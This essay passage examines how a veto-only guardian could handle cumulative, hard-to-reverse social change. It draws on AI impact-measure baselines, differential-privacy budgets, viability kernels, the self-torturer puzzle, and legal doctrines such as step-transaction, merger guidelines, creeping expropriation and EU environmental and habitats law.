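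Something similar could happen with a veto. If a firm has committed itself to dropping human oversight next year, then by next year oversight is already ending by default, and a body that compares each step with the default would find nothing to object to. Krakovna and colleagues mention a cruder version, in which a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats counts as harmless. In a society already heading for a serious loss, everybody could excuse a harmful step by comparing it with that loss.

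A combination of existing baselines might work quite well for cumulative lock-in, although Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new one. The body could use the stepwise baseline to measure each act's impact, excluding the effects of the drought and other people's behaviour, and then add up these impacts from a fixed date. The stepwise baseline counts each act only once, but this does no harm as long as somebody keeps the total.

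### Adding up the losses

A limit on the total is easier to understand in moves than in scores. With the numbers above, a score of 0.9 means it takes about ten moves to get back. Each step uses up five, so the limit allows two steps but not a third.

People who protect personal data already use budgets of this kind. Suppose a firm with 100 employees publishes their average salary, £40,000, and later publishes the average for everyone except employee 1234, £39,500. Neither figure alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they show that employee 1234 earns £89,500, which is the total payroll of £4,000,000 minus the £3,910,500 earned by the other 99. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern to explain why checking each release separately is not enough.

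Differential privacy is a method for limiting the total leak. Before publishing an answer, a computer adds random noise to it, enough to satisfy

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(same result from D′) + δ

where D and D′ are two databases that differ only in one person's record, and "result" can be any set of possible answers. If ε is small, the answers look almost the same whether or not that person is in the data. (The term δ is a tiny allowance for rare failures.) At an ε of 0.1, including her can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, leaving δ aside.

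The losses add up. If one query has a loss of ε₁ and another ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The owner of the data can therefore set a total budget of 1 and answer ten queries at 0.1 each. After those ten queries, a result could be up to 2.7 times as likely with a given person in the data as without her. The owner then refuses the eleventh query, although it is no more revealing than the first. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology firms have deployed the method successfully.

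The scheme shows that a cumulative budget can be a precise rule that people follow in practice, but it depends on three things that a guardian of society's options would lack. First, privacy loss has an exact unit, whereas nobody has one for lost options. Second, the combined privacy loss provably never exceeds the sum of the losses from the individual queries, whatever the queries are. The combined loss from social steps can be far larger than the sum, as it is when the ministry closes its third school. Third, the owner holds the data and sees every query, but people can change a society without asking anyone.

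A budget for options could be more forgiving than a privacy budget in another respect, because lost options sometimes come back. Luo and colleagues point out that a computer's processor is free again after a task finishes, whereas privacy, once used up, never returns. If the ministry reopened the port school, the body could reasonably add something to the budget.

The details of such a budget can also defeat its purpose. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that gives each analyst a separate budget, assumes that analysts don't work together and refreshes the budgets after a set period. This is a sensible compromise for a company that wants its data to stay useful, but as a rule against cumulative lock-in it would permit nearly everything, because the losses that matter come from many people over many periods.

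In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord mentions a similar possibility for existential risk, which is to keep the total across all future centuries within a strict budget. A fixed limit for each century would not achieve this, since even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if repeated often enough. The risk has to fall every century to stay within a total of 10 per cent for ever, for example from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on. Ord sees a tension here, because a strict budget is itself a kind of lock-in. He raises the alternative of a commitment that would only be very hard to overturn, like a constitution.

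People would constantly press to reset a budget like this. Those who had come through the first century safely could point out that its 5 per cent risk no longer threatens anyone, and ask to start again with the full 10 per cent. If people did this every century and ran a 5 per cent risk each time, humanity would have only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty centuries.

### Leaving room to stop

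A budget shows the body how much people have lost so far, but a loss can become unavoidable before they have lost anything. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If it starts braking 60 metres from a cliff edge, it will go over, even though it is undamaged at that point.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to deal with situations like this. The first step is to list the conditions to preserve, such as staying on the road. The "viability kernel" is the set of all states from which some course of action preserves those conditions forever. The car is inside the kernel at 80 metres but outside it at 60. A body that used this rule would forbid any act that took society out of the kernel, even if nothing bad had happened yet. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits the term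 to Aubin's work of 1991.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a paper on the robustness of moving systems such as robots, gives a procedure for finding the kernel. It starts with every state in which at least one available action avoids immediate failure. It then removes any state from which every action leads either to failure or to a state already removed, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The removed states are those in which failure can be avoided at first but not indefinitely, and the remaining states form the kernel. *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (2020) notes that computing the kernel is not easy in general, and a society has vastly more states than a robot.

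Lakes are a standard example. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) studies a lake where people want to keep the water clear and the neighbouring farms in business. From some states, even the most severe control cannot save both. The earlier lake model, with b at 0.6, shows roughly where the boundary lies. Suppose the village needs at least 95 farms to survive, and the 103rd farm has just opened. Phosphorus in the algae starts to climb from about 0.4. Until it reaches 0.61, the villagers can still bring back clear water by closing eight farms at once. Above 0.61, the lake will turn green even with only 95 farms.

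The kernel therefore depends on what people can do. If they can close farms quickly, the state with 103 farms is inside the kernel for a while, and the body has no reason to refuse the 103rd application. But a veto-only body cannot close farms, and it might be rash to assume that anyone else will. If refusing new farms is the only control, 103 farms is outside the kernel from the start, and even 102 leaves almost no margin for bad weather.

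The body could keep society within a set of states that it knows to be safe, without knowing the whole kernel. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* notes that any smaller set in which people can remain indefinitely must lie inside the kernel. With 89 farms or fewer, this lake returns to clear water however much phosphorus it contains. A limit of 89 would therefore be safe even if the body had little idea how much phosphorus was in the water, but it would rule out thirteen farms that the lake could have supported in good weather.

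For the midwifery schools, this rule usually gives the same answer as judging acts in context, since one healthy school can keep itself going. But if everyone at the school in the capital were about to retire and nobody were training to replace them, that one school would not be enough. The body would then have to stop the ministry from closing the school at the port, which it might not do if it judged that closure in context.

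The theory adds much less in the case of the forty small steps. If an option counts as open whenever people could eventually return to it, however difficult the return, all forty states are in the kernel. If it counts as open only while the way back takes ten moves or fewer, the rule forbids the third step, exactly as the budget does, but someone still has to choose the ten-move limit.

Somebody also has to choose which options the body should protect. No rule can preserve both clear water and room for 150 farms on this lake. A veto was attractive partly because people with different values could all accept it while they argued, but in a case like this they would have to settle part of the argument before the body could start work.

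### Who pays, and who hurries

Both the budget and the kernel can stop a cumulative sequence, but they put the whole burden on whoever comes last. The 103rd farmer would do no more harm than any of the 102 before her. She just applied later, perhaps because she was younger or took longer to save the money. On a larger scale, the latecomers might be poor countries that wanted to do what rich ones had already done.

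The obvious remedy would be for all 103 farms to cut their runoff by 1 per cent. The lake would then receive slightly less phosphorus than it did from 102 farms, and everyone could stay. A veto-only body cannot order these cuts. On its own, it can only refuse the newcomer or let the lake turn green. It could approve her application if the established farmers agreed among themselves to make room for her, but they have no particular reason to agree while the veto protects the lake for them by keeping her out.

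A fair share is harder to define when the steps depend on one another. If each closure is judged in context, the school in the capital is responsible for the entire loss of midwifery training, only because it closed last. One could instead average over the six possible orders of closure, which would make each school responsible for a third. That seems fairer, but the body would then count a third of a catastrophe against closing the hill school when the other two were open and might well have stayed open.

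In privacy budgeting, the same problem appears as an advantage for whoever comes first. *DProvDB* (2023) points out that an outside analyst with low privileges could use up the entire budget before a trusted insider had asked anything. It proposes setting each analyst's share in advance according to their standing. This works in an organisation that has already ranked its analysts, but states would probably not accept a ranking from a body meant to have almost no power.

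A public budget also encourages people to use it up quickly. Suppose there are 60 farms and the body has announced that it will block any beyond 102. A family that might want a farm in twenty years now has to apply at once or risk never having one. The remaining 42 places, which might otherwise have lasted for decades, could be taken within a year. The limit would still hold, but people would reach it sooner, with less time to learn whether it was set at the right number.

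Luo and colleagues address this by releasing a privacy budget gradually, so that some is always left for later projects. When projects compete, those asking for the smallest share go first, and each gets all it asked for or nothing. They prove that nobody gains by asking for more than they need. The proof applies to a firm that trusts its programmers and can tell its projects apart. A landowner could evade the rule by applying under several names, and rival states might not wait for the next release. Still, gradual release is probably the best available answer to a rush, and a veto-only body could adopt it without new powers because it only has to refuse applications that come too soon.

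### Where to stop

Even if the body had a fair way to share its budget, it would have to explain why the limit falls where it does. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Every week he may turn the dial up one setting in return for a large payment. He can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each offer seems worth taking. If he always accepts, he ends up in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be free of the pain.

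He can never turn the dial down. A veto on irreversible acts would therefore forbid the first turn, which would spare him the agony but also deny him some money well worth having. Since every turn is equally irreversible, the body cannot use irreversibility to decide which one to forbid. It has the same problem with the forty small steps, because they are all equally easy to undo.

Quinn thought the man should consider the whole sequence, choose a reasonable stopping point and stick to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson agrees, and says he would accept an occasional ache in his arm for £50,000. He admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would have been just as reasonable. He thinks the target of limiting global warming to 2°C could also have been slightly higher or lower, but argues that people should keep to it anyway.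 Almost any single policy makes a negligible difference to the climate, so a government that judged each one separately would always find a reason to drop it.

Some philosophers deny that the stopping point is arbitrary. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who would let the man try the settings many times and describe how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next setting up 4 per cent. That small difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he can't tell on any one occasion. A rational person would take it into account and eventually reach a setting where the next payment wasn't worth the extra pain.

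Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of cigarettes. Suppose each one carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. Someone who smoked twenty a day for forty years would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting it. Yet every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so the trade-off never gets worse. It is surely reasonable to smoke a few and then quit, but the standard theory of rational choice seems to allow only accepting every cigarette or refusing them all. The forty small steps have much the same structure, since each one adds the same five moves to the way back.

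Tenenbaum and Raffman think that what is rational in a series of choices can differ from what is rational in a single choice. They imagine Barry, whose back pain is about as bad as the pain from a fairly high setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows there will be no second offer. He may certainly accept, even if a self-torturer with the same pain should already have stopped. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book, who can take any particular afternoon off and still finish, but not every afternoon. She is rationally required to work on enough afternoons, but not on any particular one.

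This would help the body with its most awkward task, which is refusing a farmer whose application is no worse than the earlier ones. It could admit this to her and explain that it is applying a policy to the whole series, that the policy needs a limit somewhere, and that no other limit would have been better. This may not console her much, but she would have a stronger complaint if the body had chosen the limit after learning who would be refused. The body should therefore announce the limit early, even at the risk of starting a rush of applications.

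The argument has critics. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) maintains that people's interest in avoiding pain is graded, so each small increase matters a little. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that many of their examples are only the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, though removing all of them does. Everyone has to deal with this paradox, so he doubts that it shows anything special about rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that even if each turn of the dial is better for the man than stopping, it does not follow that he should always turn it.

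If the critics are right that the harm is graded, there is a best place to stop, where the next step would do more harm than good. To find it, the body would have to weigh each step's benefits against its harm, but its mandate doesn't cover benefits. Charging everyone a small price for the harm they do would often make more sense, but a body with only a veto can't do that. So it will probably have to choose a somewhat arbitrary limit, whichever side is right. The main danger is that it will then give way to an applicant who points out, correctly, that one more step would make no noticeable difference. If it accepts that argument once, it will have no good reason to reject it the next time, and it will end up where the self-torturer does.

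### Failures to act, and what is already gone

All four rules apply only when someone proposes an action. The American minimum wage lost a third of its value without anyone proposing it, so a veto-only body would have had nothing to block.

The AI research has a similar gap, which is deliberate. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing is never penalized. In the discussion under Vika's post, a reader asks whether a measure of impact should treat letting someone die differently from leaving someone alive, and Vika answers that such measures do not make these judgments. If a person dies while the agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable for a robot with one job, but for a society it leaves out a large part of the problem. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is not always safe even for a machine, since a car that stops steering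 on a motorway will probably crash.

Suppose the way back to the starting point gets one move longer every year without anyone acting, because experts retire and records decay. If the limit is ten moves, society will pass it in the eleventh year even if the body forbids every proposed act. In viability theory, the kernel is then empty, meaning that there is no state from which refusal alone can preserve the option of returning. Preserving it requires someone to train new experts and copy the records.

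The body might try to get round this by treating a failure to act as an act. For instance, it could forbid the ministry to let its last school run down. But the ministry could obey only by hiring and paying teachers, so the ban would be an order to spend money. A body that issued many such bans would be directing public spending, although its founders gave it no power to order anything and probably provided no way to hold it to account for that spending.

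A veto also cannot restore what people have already lost. If the body starts after the fortieth small step, it can prevent a forty-first, but the score for returning to the start will stay at 0.13. If the lake is already green, the water will not clear even if the body refuses new farms forever.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses the term "capture basin" for the set of states from which people can still reach a chosen target. The green lake is in the capture basin of the clear one because closing fourteen farms would restore it. If nobody closes them, the lake will become clear only from states where it would recover unaided.

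A veto can also prevent repair. If a lake stays green after the inflow stops, people might have to introduce a different kind of fish to clear it. Once the fish had bred, nobody could remove them all, so a body that took its mandate literally would have to forbid the one measure that might work.

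## How do courts and regulators treat many small acts as one?

Courts and regulators often hear that one more small step makes no difference, sometimes from a person who has deliberately divided a large act into parts. A forester may plant just under the area that would require an environmental study, or a company may buy its rivals one at a time. Several branches of law let officials treat such parts as a single act, but they require different connections between the parts. Tax law usually requires a plan that links them, while in environmental law a shared effect can be enough.

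### Steps that somebody intended from the start

American courts use the step-transaction doctrine to decide how to tax people who reach a result through several formal steps. They have three tests for treating the steps as one. Under the binding-commitment test, somebody must already have been legally bound to take the later steps when the first one happened. Under the end-result test, the parties must have intended the steps from the start as parts of one transaction. Under the interdependence test, the earlier steps must have been pointless without the later ones.

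Two cases about McDonald's restaurants show how much can depend on intention. If a company pays for a business with its own shares and the sellers keep a stake, American tax law can treat the deal as a reorganisation, which postpones the sellers' tax. If the sellers are really cashing out, it is an ordinary purchase. In 1973 McDonald's took over the restaurants of a group of franchise holders and paid them in shares, though they wanted cash. They sold nearly all the shares about six months later. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), a federal appeals court treated the takeover and the later sale as a single deal, and so as a purchase. McDonald's had argued for this because a purchase gave it larger deductions. No contract had obliged the group to sell, but the court thought the binding-commitment test too narrow for such a case and found that the steps met the other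 two tests.

In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), another family of franchise holders also received McDonald's shares and sold nearly all of them about eight months later. The Tax Court treated these steps as separate because it believed the family had at first meant to keep the shares and then changed its mind.

In most cases of cumulative lock-in, none of the three tests would treat the steps as one. Nobody in Ithaca was bound to stop taking the train, and the people who drove did not intend the line to close. The interdependence test does not require proof of intent, but a court applying it would still keep the car journeys separate, because each was worth making whatever other travellers did later.

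Courts also apply the doctrine only after the steps have been taken. This does little harm in tax cases, where a court can leave every step in place and charge the tax that was due. The doctrine would be much less useful if the loss were something money couldn't replace.

### One buyer, many purchases

Under American merger law, the authorities can act against a series of acquisitions before it does harm, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to buy another if the effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. The law is harder to apply when a company buys fifteen small rivals and no single purchase makes much difference to competition.

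The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which both enforce the Act, addressed this in guidelines they issued in December 2023. Under *Guideline 8*, they may examine a whole series of acquisitions if one firm has an anticompetitive "pattern or strategy" of buying in the same or related lines of business. They can also consider other firms' mergers under Guideline 7, which, according to the National Law Review, covers industries where various firms are merging in succession. The agencies can treat those other mergers only as background to the deal under review and can't hold one firm liable for them.

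The FTC had already brought a case of this kind in Texas in September 2023, against the private equity firm Welsh Carson and U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP). Welsh Carson created USAP in 2012, and USAP went on to own at least fifteen anaesthesia practices, according to Troutman Pepper's *PE Firm Escapes FTC's Challenge to Texas Anesthesiology Roll-Up* (2024). The FTC alleged that the two companies had bought nearly every large practice in the state in order to raise prices. Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market* puts the alleged scale at about 1,000 doctors, with market shares of roughly 44 to 70 per cent in the main cities. USAP denies wrongdoing.

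In May 2024 a federal court allowed the claim about the series of acquisitions to proceed against USAP. It dismissed the case against Welsh Carson, which had allegedly designed the strategy but by then held only a minority stake in USAP. Welsh Carson later accepted an FTC consent order that limits its role in USAP and requires it to give notice of certain future deals.

In April 2026 the FTC (2026) reached an agreement in principle with USAP. The terms are confidential, but the agency expects the agreement to restore a competitive market. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Order on Motion for Stay* (2026) paused the case until 18 November so USAP could carry out the agreement. If the settlement holds, the FTC will have obtained a remedy about fourteen years after USAP was founded, but no court will have decided whether the series was illegal.

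The FTC's chairman said in February 2025 that the 2023 merger guidelines would remain in effect. So far they have made little visible difference to the technology companies that partly inspired them. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) examines 41 deals that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft initiated between January 2024 and June 2026. The agencies challenged none of them under Section 7, either singly or as part of a series. Snyder thinks the agencies had clear opportunities to bring a challenge, including eight AI-related deals by Alphabet.

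Snyder favours the explanation that the agencies have to predict harm before they can observe it. By contrast, when the Department of Justice sued Google for monopolising internet search, the court could examine years of contracts and their effects on rivals. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since the evidence improves as the harm gets harder to remedy. Snyder's count does not establish that any of the 41 deals was harmful, and he considers other explanations. But it suggests that letting officials look at a whole series achieves little if they can't prove what the series will lead to.

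### The last straw

Under international law, a state can breach an obligation through a series of actions or omissions that are wrongful when taken together. This rule is in Article 15 of the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The breach occurs with the act or omission that, added to the earlier ones, is enough to make the whole series wrongful. It is then treated as having begun with the first act or omission.

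Because Article 15 covers omissions, it can address some kinds of drift that a body with only veto power could not. But its scope is narrow, since the Commission had in mind obligations that concern a whole pattern of conduct, such as the prohibitions of genocide and apartheid. A collection of lawful acts does not become wrongful under Article 15 merely because their total effect is bad.

Investment tribunals apply similar reasoning to creeping expropriation, in which a state deprives a foreign investor of its property through a series of measures without openly seizing it. In *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007), the German company had a contract to build a system for immigration control and national identity cards. After a change of government, Argentina suspended the work, spent a long time renegotiating the terms, and ended the contract by decree in 2001.

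The tribunal held that this amounted to expropriation. It compared the last step in such a process to the straw that breaks the camel's back. The earlier straws may have had no perceptible effect, but they were still part of the process that led to the break. The tribunal ordered Argentina to pay about $218 million. Siemens gave up the award in 2009, after a bribery scandal that included this contract.

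Argentina's final decree raises the same question as the 103rd farm beside the lake, but the question is much easier to answer fairly when one party took every step than when 103 legally unconnected farmers each took one. Argentina could hardly complain that the tribunal had blamed the decree for damage done by earlier measures, since those were Argentina's measures too. Siemens did not have to prove that anyone had planned the whole sequence, because the law treats a country's ministries and its president as parts of one state.

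The reasoning also comes too late to prevent much. The tribunal accepted that no expropriation has occurred if the process stops before it amounts to one. An investor who sees where the measures are leading may have other claims, but cannot win an expropriation claim until the measures together amount to expropriation. The usual remedy is then compensation.

### Projects by people who have never met

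Environmental law goes furthest in treating the acts of unrelated people as one. Under a European directive of 1985, governments must assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. For many types of project, they may set a threshold so that officials need not assess every small one. The leading case on splitting projects to stay below a threshold is *Commission v Ireland* (*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 1999), in which the European Court of Justice considered Irish thresholds for forestry, land clearance and peat extraction.

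Ireland required an assessment of new forest only above 70 hectares. To stop applicants from avoiding this by planting in stages, it counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But ten neighbours could still plant 69 hectares each and cover 690 hectares of bog without an assessment. The court held that a government exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone and does not also prevent people from evading the law by splitting projects. A threshold that exempts every project of some type is acceptable only if all the exempt projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. This test applies even if the projects have no common plan or owner.

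The court gave the example of the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland that is rich in plants and ancient remains. The European Commission, which brought the case, cited a survey that had found 59 new clearances there, covering 256 hectares, none of which had been assessed. Ireland replied that the survey covered less than 1 per cent of the Burren's area, but the court still found that the clearances, considered together, were likely to have significant effects. The Commission did not have to prove that the thresholds had already caused damage, because the directive was meant to prevent damage at its source. It only had to show what the Irish rules allowed.

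The Commission lost the part of its case about intensive sheep grazing, which it said was seriously degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, more than two hundred times the area of the Burren clearances. The court agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but held that the Commission had not shown it was a "project" under the directive. Ireland had argued that it would be absurd to make a farmer seek consent whenever he wanted to graze more sheep. That objection is reasonable. The ruling left what may have been the largest cumulative change in the case outside the directive, because the change involved no distinct decision for an official to assess.

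Ireland later lowered the thresholds to 50 hectares for new forest and 30 for peat. Lower thresholds only help if people follow them, and in 2025 Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency reported 38 large peat operations running without authorisation.

The United States once had a broader rule. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued regulations for these studies. Agencies had to consider each action together with other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The regulations covered actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant", like those that affected the marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts.

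This rule was easy to remove. The first Trump administration deleted the requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. The regulations rested on a 1977 presidential order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the council concluded it lacked authority to bind other agencies without the order. It withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. After receiving about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, it confirmed the withdrawal unchanged in January 2026. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department removed its own requirement to analyse cumulative effects in February 2026.

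Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had narrowed what judges may demand of agencies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that the federal railway regulator should have given more attention to the extra drilling at one end of the oil's journey and the extra refining at the other. In May 2025 the court ruled 8–0 for the regulator. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or space, or that the agency does not control. Judges must also defer substantially to the agency's view of what to study. Agencies must still consider the foreseeable effects of the project itself, and may choose to look further.

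The court did this because it thought fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer studies and had delayed useful projects. Since almost every project affects others, some limit is necessary. But a limit based on separation in time and space tends to exclude the connections that matter in a slow sequence, where steps may be decades apart.

American environmental assessment, even at its broadest, only had to inform a decision, so an agency that found a serious cumulative effect could still approve the project. The same is broadly true under the European directive.

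### Staying just below the line

There is good evidence that people arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40 per cent more American mergers than expected just below the value at which companies must notify the authorities. The contracts for these deals tended to give the parties more room to assign a low value. The buyers' profit margins and product prices rose afterwards, which suggests that some of the deals harmed customers.

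Governments avoid thresholds too. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) examined Czech rules that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below a certain value. Contracts clustered just below that value, and those manipulated to fall there were about three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners.

Bunching of this kind is evidence that people respond to a threshold, but it doesn't measure how often they split one project into several. A buyer can also get below the threshold by negotiating a lower price for a single company. Bunching also provides no evidence about people whose acts were always small, like the farmers around the lake.

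Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), a study of American dialysis clinics, comes closer to measuring the effect of many small acts. Companies proposed more than 4,000 clinic acquisitions between 1996 and 2017, and about half were exempt from notification. Among deals that would have left an area with only one or two providers, the FTC blocked nearly all of those that companies had to report and almost none of those that were exempt. The same law against harmful mergers applied to both groups, so the difference seems to have arisen mainly because the FTC received advance notice of only one.

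A cumulative budget would remove the advantage of staying just below a threshold, but it would require every small act to be reported to whoever kept the total, which is burdensome. In 2025 the FTC began requiring a more detailed merger notification form, on which the company being bought, as well as the buyer, had to list certain earlier acquisitions. McDermott's *US M&A activity* reports that a federal court struck the form down in February 2026. The FTC has appealed, but for now it must accept the older, less demanding form.

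### Sequences without a planner

The rules compare as follows. The last row is another European environmental law, which governs protected habitats.

| Rule | Must there be a plan? | Can it join the acts of strangers? | When does it apply? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-transaction doctrine | Usually | Not if they act independently | After the steps | Tax on the combined transaction |
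| Guideline 8 | A pattern or strategy | No, only one firm's purchases | Before or after a purchase | A lawsuit to block or undo purchases |
| Creeping expropriation | No | No, one state must be responsible | After the last step | Compensation |
| European project assessment | No | Yes | Before approval | A study |
| American cumulative-effects rule, now withdrawn | No | Yes | Before approval | A study |
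| European habitats law | No | Yes | Before approval | Refusal, with limited exceptions |

Apart from the habitats law, rules that can combine the acts of unrelated parties lead only to a study, and a single responsible party is required before a rule can cost anyone money or property. This is partly a matter of fairness, since a company can answer for the combined effect of its own fifteen purchases but hardly for fourteen that others made. Evidence is also easier to find when one party had a plan. A firm's letters and minutes may show what it was trying to achieve, but there are no such documents for a hundred families who each bought a car.

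Existing law would be most useful to a guardian against cumulative lock-in when someone is using salami tactics, and least useful when nobody planned the change. The guardian could not expect rules copied from tax or merger law to cover Kahn's travellers or the spread of digital minds from many separate makers. It would need a rule that applies to combined effects regardless of who caused them and that leads to more than a report.

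European habitats law comes close to such a rule. Under a 1992 directive, authorities may normally approve a project only if they are certain that it will not harm a protected site, either alone or in combination with other projects. In the Netherlands, nitrogen from farms, traffic and building work settles on protected heaths and bogs and damages their plants. No single farm is responsible for most of it. In 2015 the Dutch government introduced a programme that let authorities approve new sources of nitrogen on the expectation that other measures would reduce nitrogen later. Some farms that added only a little did not need a permit.

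In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the programme, ruling that the authorities could not rely on reductions that were still uncertain. The ruling put about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects in doubt. Farmers who had relied on the exemption for small amounts were left without a valid permit, and thousands of farmers drove tractors to The Hague in protest. Still, the court was sensible not to count on future reductions.

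The ruling made new nitrogen emissions much harder to approve, but blocking new cowsheds did not reduce emissions from existing sources, which were already too high for the protected sites. The Dutch government therefore offered to buy out livestock farmers near those sites, which required public money and the authority to spend it.

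## What would a wider mandate cost, and what could do its work?

European habitats law lets authorities refuse a project because of its combined effect with others, but only to protect certain sites. If the guardian had the same power over society as a whole, it could forbid an easily reversible act when the sequence it belonged to was closing off too many of humanity's options. It could stop the 103rd farm or the fifteenth purchase of an anaesthesia practice, but it would also have authority over many activities that nobody considers a threat.

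### How far the mandate would reach

Hanson's point about correlated small choices poses the greatest problem for a guardian that may block sequences of steps. If most social change is cumulative and hard to undo, authority over all such change would extend to ordinary life.

The decline of Irish is a good example. Around 1800, perhaps half the people of Ireland spoke Irish, but by 1901 only about one in seven did. Famine and emigration caused much of the decline, but many parents also spoke English to their children because it would help them find work. Any family could have switched back, yet the Irish state has promoted the language for a century without making it the everyday speech of most of the country. To prevent the loss, a guardian in 1800 would have had to tell parents which language to speak at home.

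Family size is similar, since a country changes thoroughly when couples have two children instead of five. South Korea's government has spent heavily since the 2000s to raise the birth rate, with little success. Trade can work like the closure of the midwifery schools. A country that buys cheaper steel abroad closes its mills one by one, and eventually nobody there knows how to run a steel mill.

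A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* gives an example from technology, imagining that scientists learn to stop ageing within a century. A society of ageless people might be very hard to reverse, so a guardian would have reason to delay the technology. But the commenter doubts that any government could fund Alzheimer's research and drugs against ageing cells while banning, for thousands of years, everything that extends life beyond 120.

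If the guardian's founders exempted private life from its mandate, they would also exempt Kahn's travellers, and probably the firms that replace their accountants with AI one at a time. The mandate would then not cover much of what people fear from gradual disempowerment.

### Too loose or too tight

Suppose ordinary change makes returning to the starting point 10 units harder each year. One company's slow takeover of the economy adds another unit a year and becomes permanent after fifty years. If the guardian allows 1,000 units in total, it will not intervene until the ninety-first year, four decades too late. If it allows 500, it will intervene in the forty-sixth year, just in time, but it will then have to forbid all ordinary change as well.

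A yearly limit works no better. If the guardian allowed 10 units a year, the company could keep taking its 1 unit, leaving 9 for everyone else. The guardian would block a lot of harmless change without slowing the capture.

To do better, the guardian would have to treat the company's growth differently from everything else, perhaps with a separate limit on how much of the economy anyone may own. This seems sensible, and antitrust law already does something like it. But the guardian would then have to judge which changes matter most, and a veto on irreversible acts was meant to avoid that judgment.

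### Gradual change that was worth having

Even a guardian that could recognise every cumulative, hard-to-reverse change might do great harm by stopping them all, because some, such as the spread of the vote in Britain, are beneficial.

Earl Grey, whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832, opposed universal suffrage and hoped that a moderate reform would end demands for it. Parliament extended the vote again in 1867 and 1884, after which about 60 per cent of men could vote. In 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over thirty, and the electorate grew from 7.7 million to 21.4 million. Women gained the vote on equal terms in 1928. Each extension created voters who could punish politicians for reversing it, and many of them supported the next one, which is the kind of slippery slope Volokh describes. Parliament could legally have repealed any of these Acts by a simple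 majority, but by 1928 a return to the electorate of 1831 was almost unthinkable.

A guardian that measured change from 1831 might have allowed the first Act or two and then blocked the rest. Women would then have been denied the vote because other groups had gained it first, just as the 103rd farmer was refused because others had applied first.

Wider suffrage seems to have opened more options than it closed, because more people could influence what their country did. But most members of the Parliament of 1831 would have counted those options differently, and people today judge the change by values it helped to produce. A population whose makers had chosen its opinions would also approve of its own history, so later approval is weak evidence that a change was good. A better argument for wider suffrage is that people have an interest in the laws they must obey.

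It also would not always have been better to keep reversal easy. Black voters in Louisiana, for example, needed a right that was harder to take away. The state had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896, but fewer than 1,400 in 1904, after it adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests for voting.

### Would a static society reflect well?

Tight limits on change might also defeat the purpose of waiting. Critics of the long reflection argue that people reason well partly because they suffer when they don't. Hunters with false beliefs about their prey go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. In a society without war, growth or expansion, fewer bad ideas would be tested this way, so more could spread because they were pleasant to believe or useful for shaming rivals. If total wealth stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense.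 People would then have more reason to argue that they deserved more, and less reason to care whether their arguments were true.

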